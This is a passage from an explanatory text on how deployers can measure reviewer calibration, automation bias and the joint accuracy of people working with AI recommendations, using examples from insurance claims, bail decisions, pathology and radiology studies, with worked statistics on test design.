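To measure calibration, the deployer uses files with known answers and asks reviewers for a probability for each file. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) calculate two scores from such probabilities. Ability is the share of answers on the right side of 50%. Confidence is the probability the reviewer gives to the side she chose, so an officer who sees a 20% chance that a claim is bad is 80% confident that it is good.

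If an officer's confidence averages 85% but she is right 70% of the time, she is overconfident by 15 points. The calibration score ignores the direction of the gap and adds a minus sign so that higher is better:

calibration = −|85 − 70| = −15 points.

This score can hide mistakes that cancel out. The officer might be 95% confident about 50 files and right on 80% of them, then 60% confident about another 50 and right on 75%. Her average confidence and her accuracy would both be 77.5%, so her score would be zero, although she was 15 points overconfident on half the files and 15 points underconfident on the rest. Grouping her answers by confidence would reveal this, but it takes many more files.

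### Comparing officials who receive cases at random

Courts and claims departments often assign cases by rota. If cases are assigned at random, officials should receive similar mixes of cases, and large differences in their decisions must come from the officials. The deployer checks that the assignment was close to random, calculates how often each official says yes, and allows for the differences that chance would produce.

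In the earlier example, the difference between the two claims officers would be obvious at once, because Anna rejected 170 of 1,000 claims and Ben rejected 65. Nobody needs to create test files or know the right answers to see this difference, and officers can't behave differently for a test that uses decisions they have already made.

The comparison doesn't show which officer has the better threshold, or whether every officer in the department is too strict. Different rejection rates can also reflect differences in skill, because an officer who finds it hard to tell good claims from bad may reject more claims to be safe.

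### When the outcome is missing

Past records often contain the right answer for only some cases. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes the same problem in college admissions, where a college may see results only for the students it admitted. A decision can also change the outcome. An emergency doctor's first diagnosis determines the treatment, which affects whether the patient recovers, so recovery is not an independent check on the diagnosis.

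Suppose a bank's officers approve 600 of 1,000 loan applications, and 540 of those borrowers repay while 60 default. If all 400 refused applicants would have repaid, every refusal was a mistake and the officers' accuracy was 54%. If all 400 would have defaulted, their accuracy was 94%. The bank's records are consistent with any accuracy in that range.

Software trained on these records also lacks data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The applicants include 200 people with short credit histories. Officers interview them and lend to the 50 who seem most reliable, of whom 5 default. The software's training data therefore shows a default rate of 10% for people with short histories. If 60 of the other 150 would have defaulted, the true rate for the group is 65 in 200, or 32.5%. Testing the software on past loans will miss the error, because those loans also exclude the 150 people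 who were rejected.

The bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 10 default, it would estimate that 100 of the 400 would default. With such a small sample, the true number could easily be from about 45 to 155. The bank also loses money on the defaults. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants to collect this kind of data.

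Randomly assigning cases to decision-makers is a cheaper remedy, and Kleinberg and colleagues used it in the bail study. For example, a lenient loan officer and a strict one might each receive 1,000 similar applications. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 96 default, while the strict officer approves 600, of whom 60 default. The software then ranks the lenient officer's 800 borrowers by risk and removes the riskiest 200. The bank knows what happened to all 800, so it can count the defaults among the remaining 600. If there are 40, the software did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

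This comparison doesn't cover the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. It also works only if the two officers are about equally good at noticing risks that the file doesn't show. In medicine, researchers often avoid the problem by having a panel of experts decide what the right answer was, but the experts may share the errors that the study is meant to find.

### Whether a baseline predicts who gains

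If a baseline could show who would benefit from AI recommendations, a deployer could use it to decide whom to train or who should have the AI. Caplin and colleagues tested this with 732 people recruited online, who judged whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. The researchers measured participants' ability and calibration on the photographs without AI estimates, and their improvement on the photographs with them.

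People without AI were right about 65.5% of the time, and the AI's estimates added 6.9 points. People whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained about 2.2 points less than others with the same calibration, and people whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more than others with the same ability. By the same equation, people with low ability who knew it gained nearly 10 points, while able people with poor calibration gained less than 3.

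When working alone, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Overconfident people lost more by ignoring the AI when it was right, and underconfident people lost more by following it when it was wrong. The researchers estimated that AI reduced the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and that perfect calibration would have increased the reduction to 61%. They cite evidence that some training courses of less than an hour improve calibration, but they didn't test whether this training would increase the gains from AI.

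*Management Science* published the study in 2026 as *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. Judging ages from photographs is far from professional work, so Martin, one of its authors, looked for the same pattern among doctors. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed data on 227 radiologists from an experiment in which they read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Their accuracy was 90.09% alone and 90.61% with AI, or about five fewer errors in every 1,000 judgements.

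Martin measured each radiologist's ability and calibration on X-rays from different patients than the ones he used to measure improvement with AI. If he had used the same X-rays for both, a radiologist who happened to read one badly without AI would have seemed both to have low ability and to improve a lot with AI.

Lower ability and better calibration were both associated with larger gains. A radiologist one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more than an equally calibrated colleague, and one with a calibration score one standard deviation higher gained about 0.5 points more than an equally accurate colleague. Ability and calibration have to be measured together, because calibration alone had almost no association with the gain and the association with ability alone narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

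The evidence on radiologists is weaker than the evidence from the photographs. Martin did not register the analysis in advance. Of the experiment's three designs, only the one with 35 radiologists showed a significant association between calibration and gains when analysed separately. In that design, radiologists saw the AI's predictions when they looked at the same X-rays a second time, so part of their improvement may have come from the second look. The association was also no longer significant when he measured calibration by grouping the probabilities. Yu and colleagues had earlier analysed 140 radiologists from the same project and found that performance without AI didn't consistently predict who benefited.

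Who gains from AI advice also depends on how good the AI is. The AI that judged ages was better than about 94% of the people, so weak performers could gain just by following it. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, people and the model were about equally good at the task, and people who made better forecasts were also better at detecting when the model would help. A deployer shouldn't assume that its weakest reviewers will gain most unless the AI is clearly better than they are.

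### Showing reviewers their own biases

People may not believe the results of a baseline study, especially if it finds that they favour one group. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested a way around this problem in nine experiments. Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings from relevant details, such as star ratings, and an irrelevant one, such as a driver's photograph or a host's name that suggested the host was Black or white.

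The researchers then showed participants a summary of either their own ratings or ratings by an algorithm trained on their ratings. The researchers explained the possible bias and asked how much it had influenced the ratings shown. Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own. This happened even when the "algorithm's" ratings were really the participant's own, and when participants could earn a bonus for matching another person's assessment of the same ratings.

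Morewedge (2024), in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, explains this as a bias blind spot. People who examine their own decisions ask whether they consciously thought about race or gender, remember that they didn't, and conclude that they were fair. They can't look inside an algorithm or another person, so they judge those decisions by their results.

In the final experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so if they thought an algorithm had made them, and the corrected ratings were less biased. A deployer could use this honestly by training a simple model on an officer's decisions, telling her that it was trained on them, and asking her to review its choices. Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* reports that Morewedge sees a use for this in training people but thinks the work is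 at an early stage. Participants corrected ratings they had already made, so the experiment doesn't establish that they would make fairer ones next time. The researchers also told them which bias to look for, so a deployer would have to find the bias first.

### Whether a baseline still holds when recommendations appear

Critics object that people may decide quite differently when they see recommendations than they did in the baseline. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a study in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, some with an estimate of the risk of reoffending and some without. Without the estimate, judges jailed 59.5% of affluent defendants and 45.8% of poorer ones. With it, they jailed 44.4% of affluent defendants and 61.2% of poorer ones. A court that knew only the baseline might have prepared for bias against affluent defendants and missed the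 bias against poorer ones. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, people who chose evenly between groups without AI followed biased recommendations when they saw them.

Defenders reply that nobody would have noticed the reversal among the judges without the group that saw no estimates. They argue that the baseline is useful as a comparison even if it doesn't predict the final decisions. The baseline may also lead the deployer to fix a problem without buying anything, for example by giving underwriters a shared scale, or to discover that its reviewers are already better than the machine.

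Baselines can also partly predict how people will decide with an AI. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals' average lean towards women disappeared when an AI ignored gender, and became a lean towards men when another AI favoured men. But their personal preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with either AI as without one. The baseline therefore helped predict who would lean further towards men or women than their colleagues, but not which way the group as a whole would lean.

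This is a good defence of measuring people first, but it doesn't justify measuring only their unaided judgement. A deployer with only a baseline knows its reviewers' initial biases but has to guess how the recommendations will affect them. The baseline can also go out of date, because repeated use of a machine can change people's own judgement, as happened with von Felten and colleagues' lopsided disease model.

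*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who used an algorithm, adds that people may rely on a tool differently outside a trial, for instance if it starts to raise more false alarms. It recommends assigning advisers to students at random, to separate the effects of the advisers' discretion from those of the tool. It also recommends recording how advisers interpret and act on the tool's output. After the launch, a deployer could also keep giving reviewers some cases without recommendations to see whether their own judgement is changing.

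## The view that the person and the machine must be tested together

Supporters of a joint test point out that testing an insurer's software and its officers separately does not show how often the officers will follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, because officers tested alone do not see any recommendations.

### Why separate scores don't predict the pair's score

Three numbers determine the pair's accuracy:

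pair accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the machine's accuracy, r is the share of cases the reviewer gets right when the machine is right, and w is the share she gets right when the machine is wrong. Testing the machine alone measures a, but measuring r and w requires a test in which reviewers see the recommendations.

Suppose the insurer's software is right on 900 of 1,000 claims. The table shows how many claims the officers get right with and without the software.

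| | Software right (900 claims) | Software wrong (100 claims) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Officers alone | 837 | 83 | 920 |
| Officers with recommendations | 873 | 25 | 898 |

With recommendations, the officers are right on 97% of the claims that the software gets right (r) and 25% of the claims that it gets wrong (w), so the pair does worse than either the officers or the software alone. The separate tests did not reveal this. The software scored 90%, the officers scored 92%, and the officers working alone were right on 83 of the 100 claims that the software got wrong.

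Officers and software with the same separate scores could also have done excellently as a pair. They are both right on 837 claims, both wrong on 17, and disagree on the other 146. Together they could get anywhere from 837 claims right, if the officers always chose the wrong answer when they disagreed with the software, to 983, if the officers always chose the right one.

Recommendations improve on the officers' own accuracy if

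a × (rise in r) > (1 − a) × (fall in w).

In the example r rises by 4 percentage points, from 93% to 97%, and w falls by 58, from 83% to 25%. The officers gain 36 right answers and lose 58. If they kept reacting in the same way, the gains and losses would balance when the software's accuracy was

0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.04) = 93.5%.

The insurer might therefore buy a better version of the software, one that is right on 95% of the next year's claims. Suppose officers alone are still right on 93% of the claims that the software gets right and 83% of those it gets wrong, or 92.5% overall. If r and w also stayed the same, the pair would be right on 93.4%. But officers who rarely see the software make a mistake may stop looking for mistakes. If w falls from 25% to 5%, the pair is right on 92.4%, slightly worse than the officers alone, even though the software makes half as many errors as before.

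In a hiring experiment by Peng and colleagues, one task was to pick out surgeons. A neural network correctly picked 89% of them, a simpler model based on word counts picked 82%, and people alone picked 61%. People reached 74% with the simpler model's recommendations but only 68% with the network's, even though the network was more accurate on its own.

People followed about 81% of the simpler model's wrong recommendations and 65% of the network's, so an auditor who looked only at wrong recommendations would have preferred the network. But the published figures imply that people were right on about 86% of the biographies that the simpler model got right, compared with 72% of those the network got right, and right recommendations were far more common than wrong ones.

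### When some errors cost more than others

The formula treats all errors alike. A deployer that doesn't can count each kind separately and weight them:

total cost = wrong payments + c × wrong rejections

where c is how many wrong payments are as bad as one wrong rejection.

The officers in the table made 80 errors alone and 102 with recommendations. The 80 might have been 60 wrong rejections and 20 wrong payments, and the 102 might have been 30 wrong rejections and 72 wrong payments. If a wrong rejection is three times as bad as a wrong payment, the weighted error total would be 200 alone and 162 with recommendations, so the recommendations would help. The two totals would be equal if a wrong rejection were about 1.7 times as bad.

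People inside the insurer may disagree about the cost ratio c, since the finance department will care more about wrong payments than the patients do. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to avoid choosing one value by working out which values would make the data favour recommendations, which would favour unaided decisions, and which leave the question open. If everyone's preferred value falls in the same range, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

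### Silent running

A joint test usually follows a baseline study. In the next step, silent running, the machine processes real cases as they arrive, and the deployer records its output without showing it to the reviewers.

Hospitals already test AI systems without showing the output to clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran to predict how long children with heart conditions would stay. Over six months, the hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions where clinicians couldn't see them, then compared them with the actual lengths of stay. Another British evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, kept the AI's findings from radiologists and used the results to choose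 the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

Silent running can reveal problems that a test on old files would miss, such as scans that arrive late or a type of patient the developer never considered. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of such local evidence as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. Silent running also gives the insurer the first two rows of the table above, because officers decide every claim without help while the software records its own answer.

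The deployer still needs an independent source of right answers. *The silent trial* describes a tool for detecting kidney obstruction, for which the right answer was whether the patient had surgery. Surgery also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences, so a tool could score well by predicting what surgeons do rather than detecting obstructions.

A review led by researchers in Adelaide found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how hospitals run them and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

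A silent run can't fill in the third row of the table. The chest X-ray evaluation hid the AI's output, partly to eliminate the risk of automation bias, so it couldn't measure that bias.

### Random assignment

To fill in the third row, the deployer randomly assigns each case to be judged by reviewers with or without a recommendation. The deployer doesn't need a separate group of cases to test the machine alone, because it can record what the machine would have recommended in every case.

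Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant on a promise to return or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to estimate risk, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a recommendation. The data cover 1,891 hearings, and the judge saw the recommendation at a randomly chosen 948 of them.

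The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of the hearings where the recommendation was visible and 69.9% of the others. So the recommendations had some influence, but the researchers found no change in the share of wrong decisions. A trial of this size could have missed a change of a few percentage points. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, and it tended to recommend bail for more people who didn't need it.

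Courts lack some outcomes, as banks do, because nobody learns how a defendant who had to pay bail would have behaved without that condition. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still lets a court measure the change in errors.

In a hypothetical experiment, a court randomly assigns 1,000 hearings to proceed without recommendations and 1,000 to proceed with them. Without recommendations, the judge releases 700 people on a promise, of whom 560 behave well and 140 don't. With recommendations, the judge releases 740, of whom 590 behave well and 150 don't. Because the assignment is random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. The judge releases 30 more of these people with recommendations, so 30 fewer have to pay bail unnecessarily. The judge also makes 10 more wrong releases, so there are 20 fewer errors in total. The court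 can calculate this difference without knowing how many unnecessary bail orders there were in either group.

This method works only if the recommendation affects the defendant solely through the judge's decision. A defendant might behave differently if the judge tells him that the computer rated him dangerous. The method also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't change decisions in other cases. This is harder to guarantee, because people who use a machine repeatedly can pick up its tendencies, as von Felten and colleagues found with their lopsided disease model.

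Assigning officers instead of cases avoids this problem, because half the officers never see a recommendation during the test. But the officers in one group may happen to be better than those in the other, so the test needs more decisions.

### How many decisions a test needs

For two equally large groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of decisions in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

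The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. To tell 92% from 90%, the insurer needs

7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200 decisions in each group.

To tell 92% from 91% it would need about 12,200, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent. If each officer works in only one group and judges 50 claims, her decisions will resemble one another, since a careful officer is careful on most of them. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With a correlation of only 0.02, the insurer has to multiply its total by

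1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98,

which gives about 6,350 decisions, or 127 officers, in each group. More officers with fewer claims each would reduce the total. So would having every officer judge some claims alone and some with recommendations, because differences between officers would then largely cancel out.

### Real errors and seeded errors

Even a large test may contain few machine errors. Software that is 95% accurate makes about 50 errors in 1,000 claims, and if officers catch a quarter of them, the true catch rate could easily be from 15% to 39%. The deployer can get a better estimate by adding seeded errors, which are recommendations it has deliberately made wrong. With 200 errors, the range narrows to about 19% to 31%.

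Adding errors to the test makes the pair look worse than it will be in use. If the software is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 test claims, officers with the same r and w as in the table will score 82.6%. The deployer corrects for this by estimating r and w from the test and putting them into the formula with the software's real accuracy, which gives 89.8% again.

The correction assumes that officers react to each recommendation in the same way however many errors they have seen, which may not be true. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people followed wrong advice more often when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A test with many seeded errors could make reviewers unusually alert and overstate how many errors they will catch at work. It is better to spread the seeded errors across many reviewers so that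 each sees only a few.

Seeded errors should also resemble the machine's real ones. If the insurer reverses correct recommendations at random, many of the errors will be on easy claims. Real errors are more likely to occur on unusual claims, where the officer may be unsure too. The deployer can collect real errors during the silent run and show them to reviewers later.

### Cadets and wrong advice

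Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups were similar in age, and everyone had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and said whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

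On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, where this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. A deployer that sees a low rate of harmful switches should check which trials the rate includes.

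The figures for rejecting right advice, 44.4% and 45.1%, are even harder to interpret. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easy trials in which an AI gave advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44% ≈ 519). It therefore appears to count cadets as rejecting right advice even when their first answer already agreed with it. The similar rates in the two groups are weak evidence that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms.

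In some trials, the advice came from a human analyst instead of an AI. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% of trials with human advice. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so people may have been responding to advice in general. A deployer that finds this pattern would achieve little by warning its reviewers specifically about computers.

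The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

The study can't establish that military training caused these differences. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were already better at the task in the practice trials, getting 77% right compared with the public's 52%. They were also 72% men, compared with 43% of the public. The adjusted estimates account for some differences between the groups but not others, such as the cadets' reasons for choosing the army. A deployer can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which of its own reviewers get training before the test.

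### Counting helpful and harmful switches

If reviewers answer both before and after seeing the recommendation, the deployer can count how many answers changed. If officers changed their answers only to agree with the software, the counts for the insurer's 1,000 claims would be as follows.

| First answer → final answer | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 837 | 25 |
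| Wrong → right (helpful switch) | 36 | 0 |
| Right → wrong (harmful switch) | 0 | 58 |
| Wrong → wrong | 27 | 17 |

The table also shows room for improvement. Officers rejected correct advice on 27 claims that they had got wrong at first, and abandoned correct first answers on 58 others.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted switches among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate. The AI was a working model, and the researchers did not plant its errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

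The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the level that a particular DNA test requires. In 560 decisions with AI, the experts followed its advice from a right estimate to a wrong one 38 times, and from a wrong estimate to a right one 29 times. The 38 harmful switches give the study's 7% rate of automation bias. As with the cadets, this is a share of all decisions, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the rate among decisions where a harmful switch was possible must be higher.

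By this count, the experts gave nine fewer right answers with the AI's advice. But their estimates were closer to the truth on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. Both results can be true because an expert who moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% reduces her error by 15 points without crossing the threshold, while one who moves from 24% to 27% when the truth is 22% makes a harmful switch by moving only 3 points. The deployer has to decide which result matters before it sees the data. For a laboratory that uses the estimate to decide whether to run the DNA test, the count of right answers matters because the decision depends on the threshold.

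Reviewers made 19 harmful switches in 280 decisions both with and without the ten-second limit. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it. A deployer that tests its reviewers without a time limit may underestimate how serious their mistakes will be when they are rushed.

Some of these switches might be occasion noise, since an expert whose first estimate was 23% could easily say 27% the next time without any AI. The judgment with AI always came second, so the study can't separate the AI's effect from this noise or from practice. A third group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how many switches occur without it. The West Point study has a similar gap, because participants who got no advice had no chance to change their answers.

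Asking reviewers for an answer before showing them the recommendation can affect their final decision. They may defend their first answer, or think harder than they would have if they had seen the recommendation from the start. If reviewers will see the recommendation immediately in their actual work, the main comparison should also show it immediately, and a smaller separate group should be used to count how often reviewers change their answers after seeing it.

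### Results by group

The deployer should compare errors across groups of people, because the bias of a person and a machine working together can be as hard to predict as their accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, people working alone picked female paralegals at a rate 9 percentage points higher than male ones. The neural network also favoured women, by 11 points. Together, the people and the network favoured women by only 3 points, a gap that chance could explain.

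The opposite happened when people chose surgeons with the help of random recommendations. People alone favoured men by 6 points and the random recommendations alone by 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. Together they favoured men by 13 points, which was significant. An auditor who tested the people and the recommendations only separately would have missed this bias.

These comparisons need large samples. If half the applicants are women, detecting a 2-point change in the accuracy gap between women and men takes about four times as many decisions as detecting a 2-point change in overall accuracy. For the insurer's test, that would mean almost 13,000 independent decisions in each arm. Most deployers can detect only large changes in group gaps and should publish the margin of error with the result.

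### A launch rule and monitoring

Before the test begins, the deployer should write down what result would justify a launch. Otherwise, someone who wants the system can search the results for a favourable one. With ten independent measures and no real effect on any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

The insurer's rule might require that officers with recommendations have a lower total cost of errors than officers alone, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in cost below zero. It might also forbid a launch if wrong rejections rise by more than one percentage point for rural patients or any other group named in advance. If the interval includes zero, the insurer extends the test or keeps its present system. Where the law would allow the software to decide alone, the rule should also include a comparison with the software alone.

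Results other than accuracy also matter. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends that comparisons of clinicians with and without AI also cover the time they take, the further tests they order and any errors with clinical consequences. If the pair is no more accurate but officers finish in half the time, the insurer may reasonably launch the system, as long as its rule allowed for this from the start.

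A successful test applies only to one version of the machine, one screen design and one group of reviewers. After the launch, the insurer should repeat a small test whenever the developer updates the software, and check regularly whether officers still catch errors. It should also watch for changes in the claims. Few organisations have published evidence about how they do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many recommendations for monitoring medical AI but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire it.

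### The objection that joint tests cost too much

Joint tests are rare, and cost is one likely reason. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials. *AI as an intervention* describes randomised trials as expensive and recommends silent trials as an earlier step that can help developers choose which model to take further.

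The insurer's larger test would need 12,700 decisions, which would take 1,270 hours at six minutes each. If officers make these decisions on real claims, they would have spent most of that time anyway. The main extra cost is establishing the right answers, for example by paying senior officers to review the claims again without seeing the earlier decisions. For a large insurer, this cost is small compared with that of thousands of wrong decisions.

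A charity with three caseworkers can't run a test of this size, but a smaller test could still rule out a bad system. The insurer's original software is 90% accurate, and its officers are 92% accurate without it. If officers using the software decide correctly on 97% of the claims it gets right, they must also decide correctly on at least 47% of the claims it gets wrong to match their accuracy without it. Suppose a test gives officers 100 wrong recommendations and they decide 25 of those claims correctly. The true share is probably between 17% and 34%, well below 47%, so the deployer can reject the system or change how people use it. A small test is much less useful for approving a system, because it can't detect a modest harm.

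Small deployers could also share a test if they use the same software in the same way. A vendor could organise it, but each deployer would still need to check that its own cases and reviewers were similar to those tested.

### The objection that test cases are artificial

People may behave differently when they know that nothing depends on their answer. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their experts saw no clinical background and may have been less careful than at work. The ten-second countdown was also unlike the pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting. The cadets answered a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and an officer in combat would be under very different pressure.

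A deployer has good reason not to base a launch on artificial cases alone. Random assignment of real cases measures the overall effect under working conditions, while old cases with seeded errors show what happens when the machine is wrong. The deployer can compare the results. If officers catch 60% of the seeded errors but only 20% of the real errors that a later review finds, the seeded errors were too easy to spot or the officers knew they were in a test.

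### The ethics of seeded errors

An insurer that deliberately seeds errors in live decisions, for example by putting "reject" beside a sick patient's sound claim, could cause the patient to go without treatment. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, no patient's care depended on the experts' answers. Formal ethics approval wasn't needed because the risk was minimal, the experts knew what the study involved and took part voluntarily, and the images came from public collections.

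The safest solution is to seed errors only in closed cases. If the deployer needs to test reviewers during ordinary work, it can mix closed cases with new ones, or hold back every seeded decision until a second person has checked it. Some checks can happen before any reviewer is involved. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that developers should document how a system handles deliberately difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before clinicians use it on patients.

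Reviewers also have a right to know that their employer is testing them, but a warning that some recommendations are wrong could make them more suspicious than usual. The deployer can tell them that seeded errors will appear from time to time without saying when. It should also promise not to discipline reviewers over their individual results, since reviewers who fear for their jobs might reject good recommendations to avoid accepting a bad one.

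Random assignment also raises a concern about fairness, because some patients' claims will go to an officer who has a recommendation and others' will not. The test is fair as long as nobody has good evidence about which group will get better decisions, and the insurer should stop it early if one group is clearly doing worse. Launching the system for everyone without a test would expose every patient to the same uncertainty and leave the insurer without a comparison group to detect any harm.

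## How people combine a recommendation with their own evidence

How much a deployer can learn from testing the AI and the reviewers separately depends on how reviewers use a recommendation. If they treat it as one more piece of evidence, the deployer can estimate how well the two should do together from how good each is and how much their evidence overlaps. But a recommendation may also change how reviewers judge. They may accept weaker evidence, read less of the file, or avoid a disagreement that could get them into trouble.

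### The arithmetic of two sources

Odds are another way of writing a probability. If 10% of claims are bad, there is one bad claim for every nine good ones, so the odds that a claim is bad are 1/9. A likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is by how many times more common it is in bad claims than in good ones. The 8 that multiplied the odds in the breast-screening example was a likelihood ratio.

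Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims and 100 are bad. Its software checks for a billing pattern that appears in 90% of bad claims and 10% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. The pattern appears in 90 bad claims and 90 good ones, so a claim with the pattern has a 50% chance of being bad. The officer looks for a gap in the treatment record, which appears in 60% of bad claims and 20% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. The gap appears in 60 bad claims and 180 good ones, so on her evidence alone, a claim with the gap has a 25% chance of being bad.

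Now take a claim with both the pattern and the gap. If the two are independent, 60% of the 90 bad claims with the pattern also have the gap, and so do 20% of the 90 good ones. That makes 54 bad claims and 18 good ones, or 75% bad. The odds give the same answer:

1/9 × 9 × 3 = 3, or 75%.

However, the officer has only the software's 50% and her own 25%, not the likelihood ratios. She might settle somewhere between the two, which would be too low. Both figures are well above the 10% base rate, so both sources count against the claim, and her combined estimate should be higher than either.

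She would also be wrong to multiply the odds of the two conclusions. The software's 50% is odds of 1 and her 25% is odds of 1/3, so the product is 1/3, or 25%, and the software's evidence has made no difference to her. Each conclusion already includes the base rate odds of 1/9, so multiplying them counts the base rate twice. Dividing the product by 1/9 removes the extra copy and gives odds of 3 again.

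The 75% is right only if the sources are independent. If the software also read the treatment record, its ratio of 9 may already include the gap. In that case the gap adds no new evidence, and the right answer is 50%, but an officer who still multiplies by 3 will get 75%. If the sources partly overlap, the right answer is between 50% and 75%. For example, if the gap is still 1.5 times as common in bad claims after allowing for everything the software used, the answer is 60%.

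Overlap can even make a person adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the officer's own reading of a different claim gives a ratio of 9, which puts her at 50%. The software's estimate uses all of her evidence plus a reassuring scan, and comes to 25%, so she should go down to 25%. But 25% is still above the base rate, so if she thinks the software's evidence is separate from hers, she will take it as a further reason for suspicion and go up to 75%.

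A decision-maker who sees only the recommendation "reject" can't properly combine it with her own evidence, because she doesn't know what base rate the software assumed or what evidence it used.

### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals combine evidence in this way, in the experiment that Martin later re-analysed. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the X-ray. In some conditions they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, trained on 224,316 X-rays, used only the image.

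The researchers used three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists read 60 patients' cases each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The breaks seem to have kept earlier sessions from affecting later ones, because the radiologists' answers moved towards an AI prediction shown in the current session but not towards one from an earlier session. The other 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

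For each possible condition, the radiologist gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Few of the conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning a randomly chosen patient with the condition had an 85% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Optimally combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88. Seeing the patient's clinical history also reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

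Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists did use the predictions, as the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, and only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought the AI was inaccurate. There was no average effect because gains in some cases were cancelled out by losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, or when they had been unsure themselves. They did worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range, or when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

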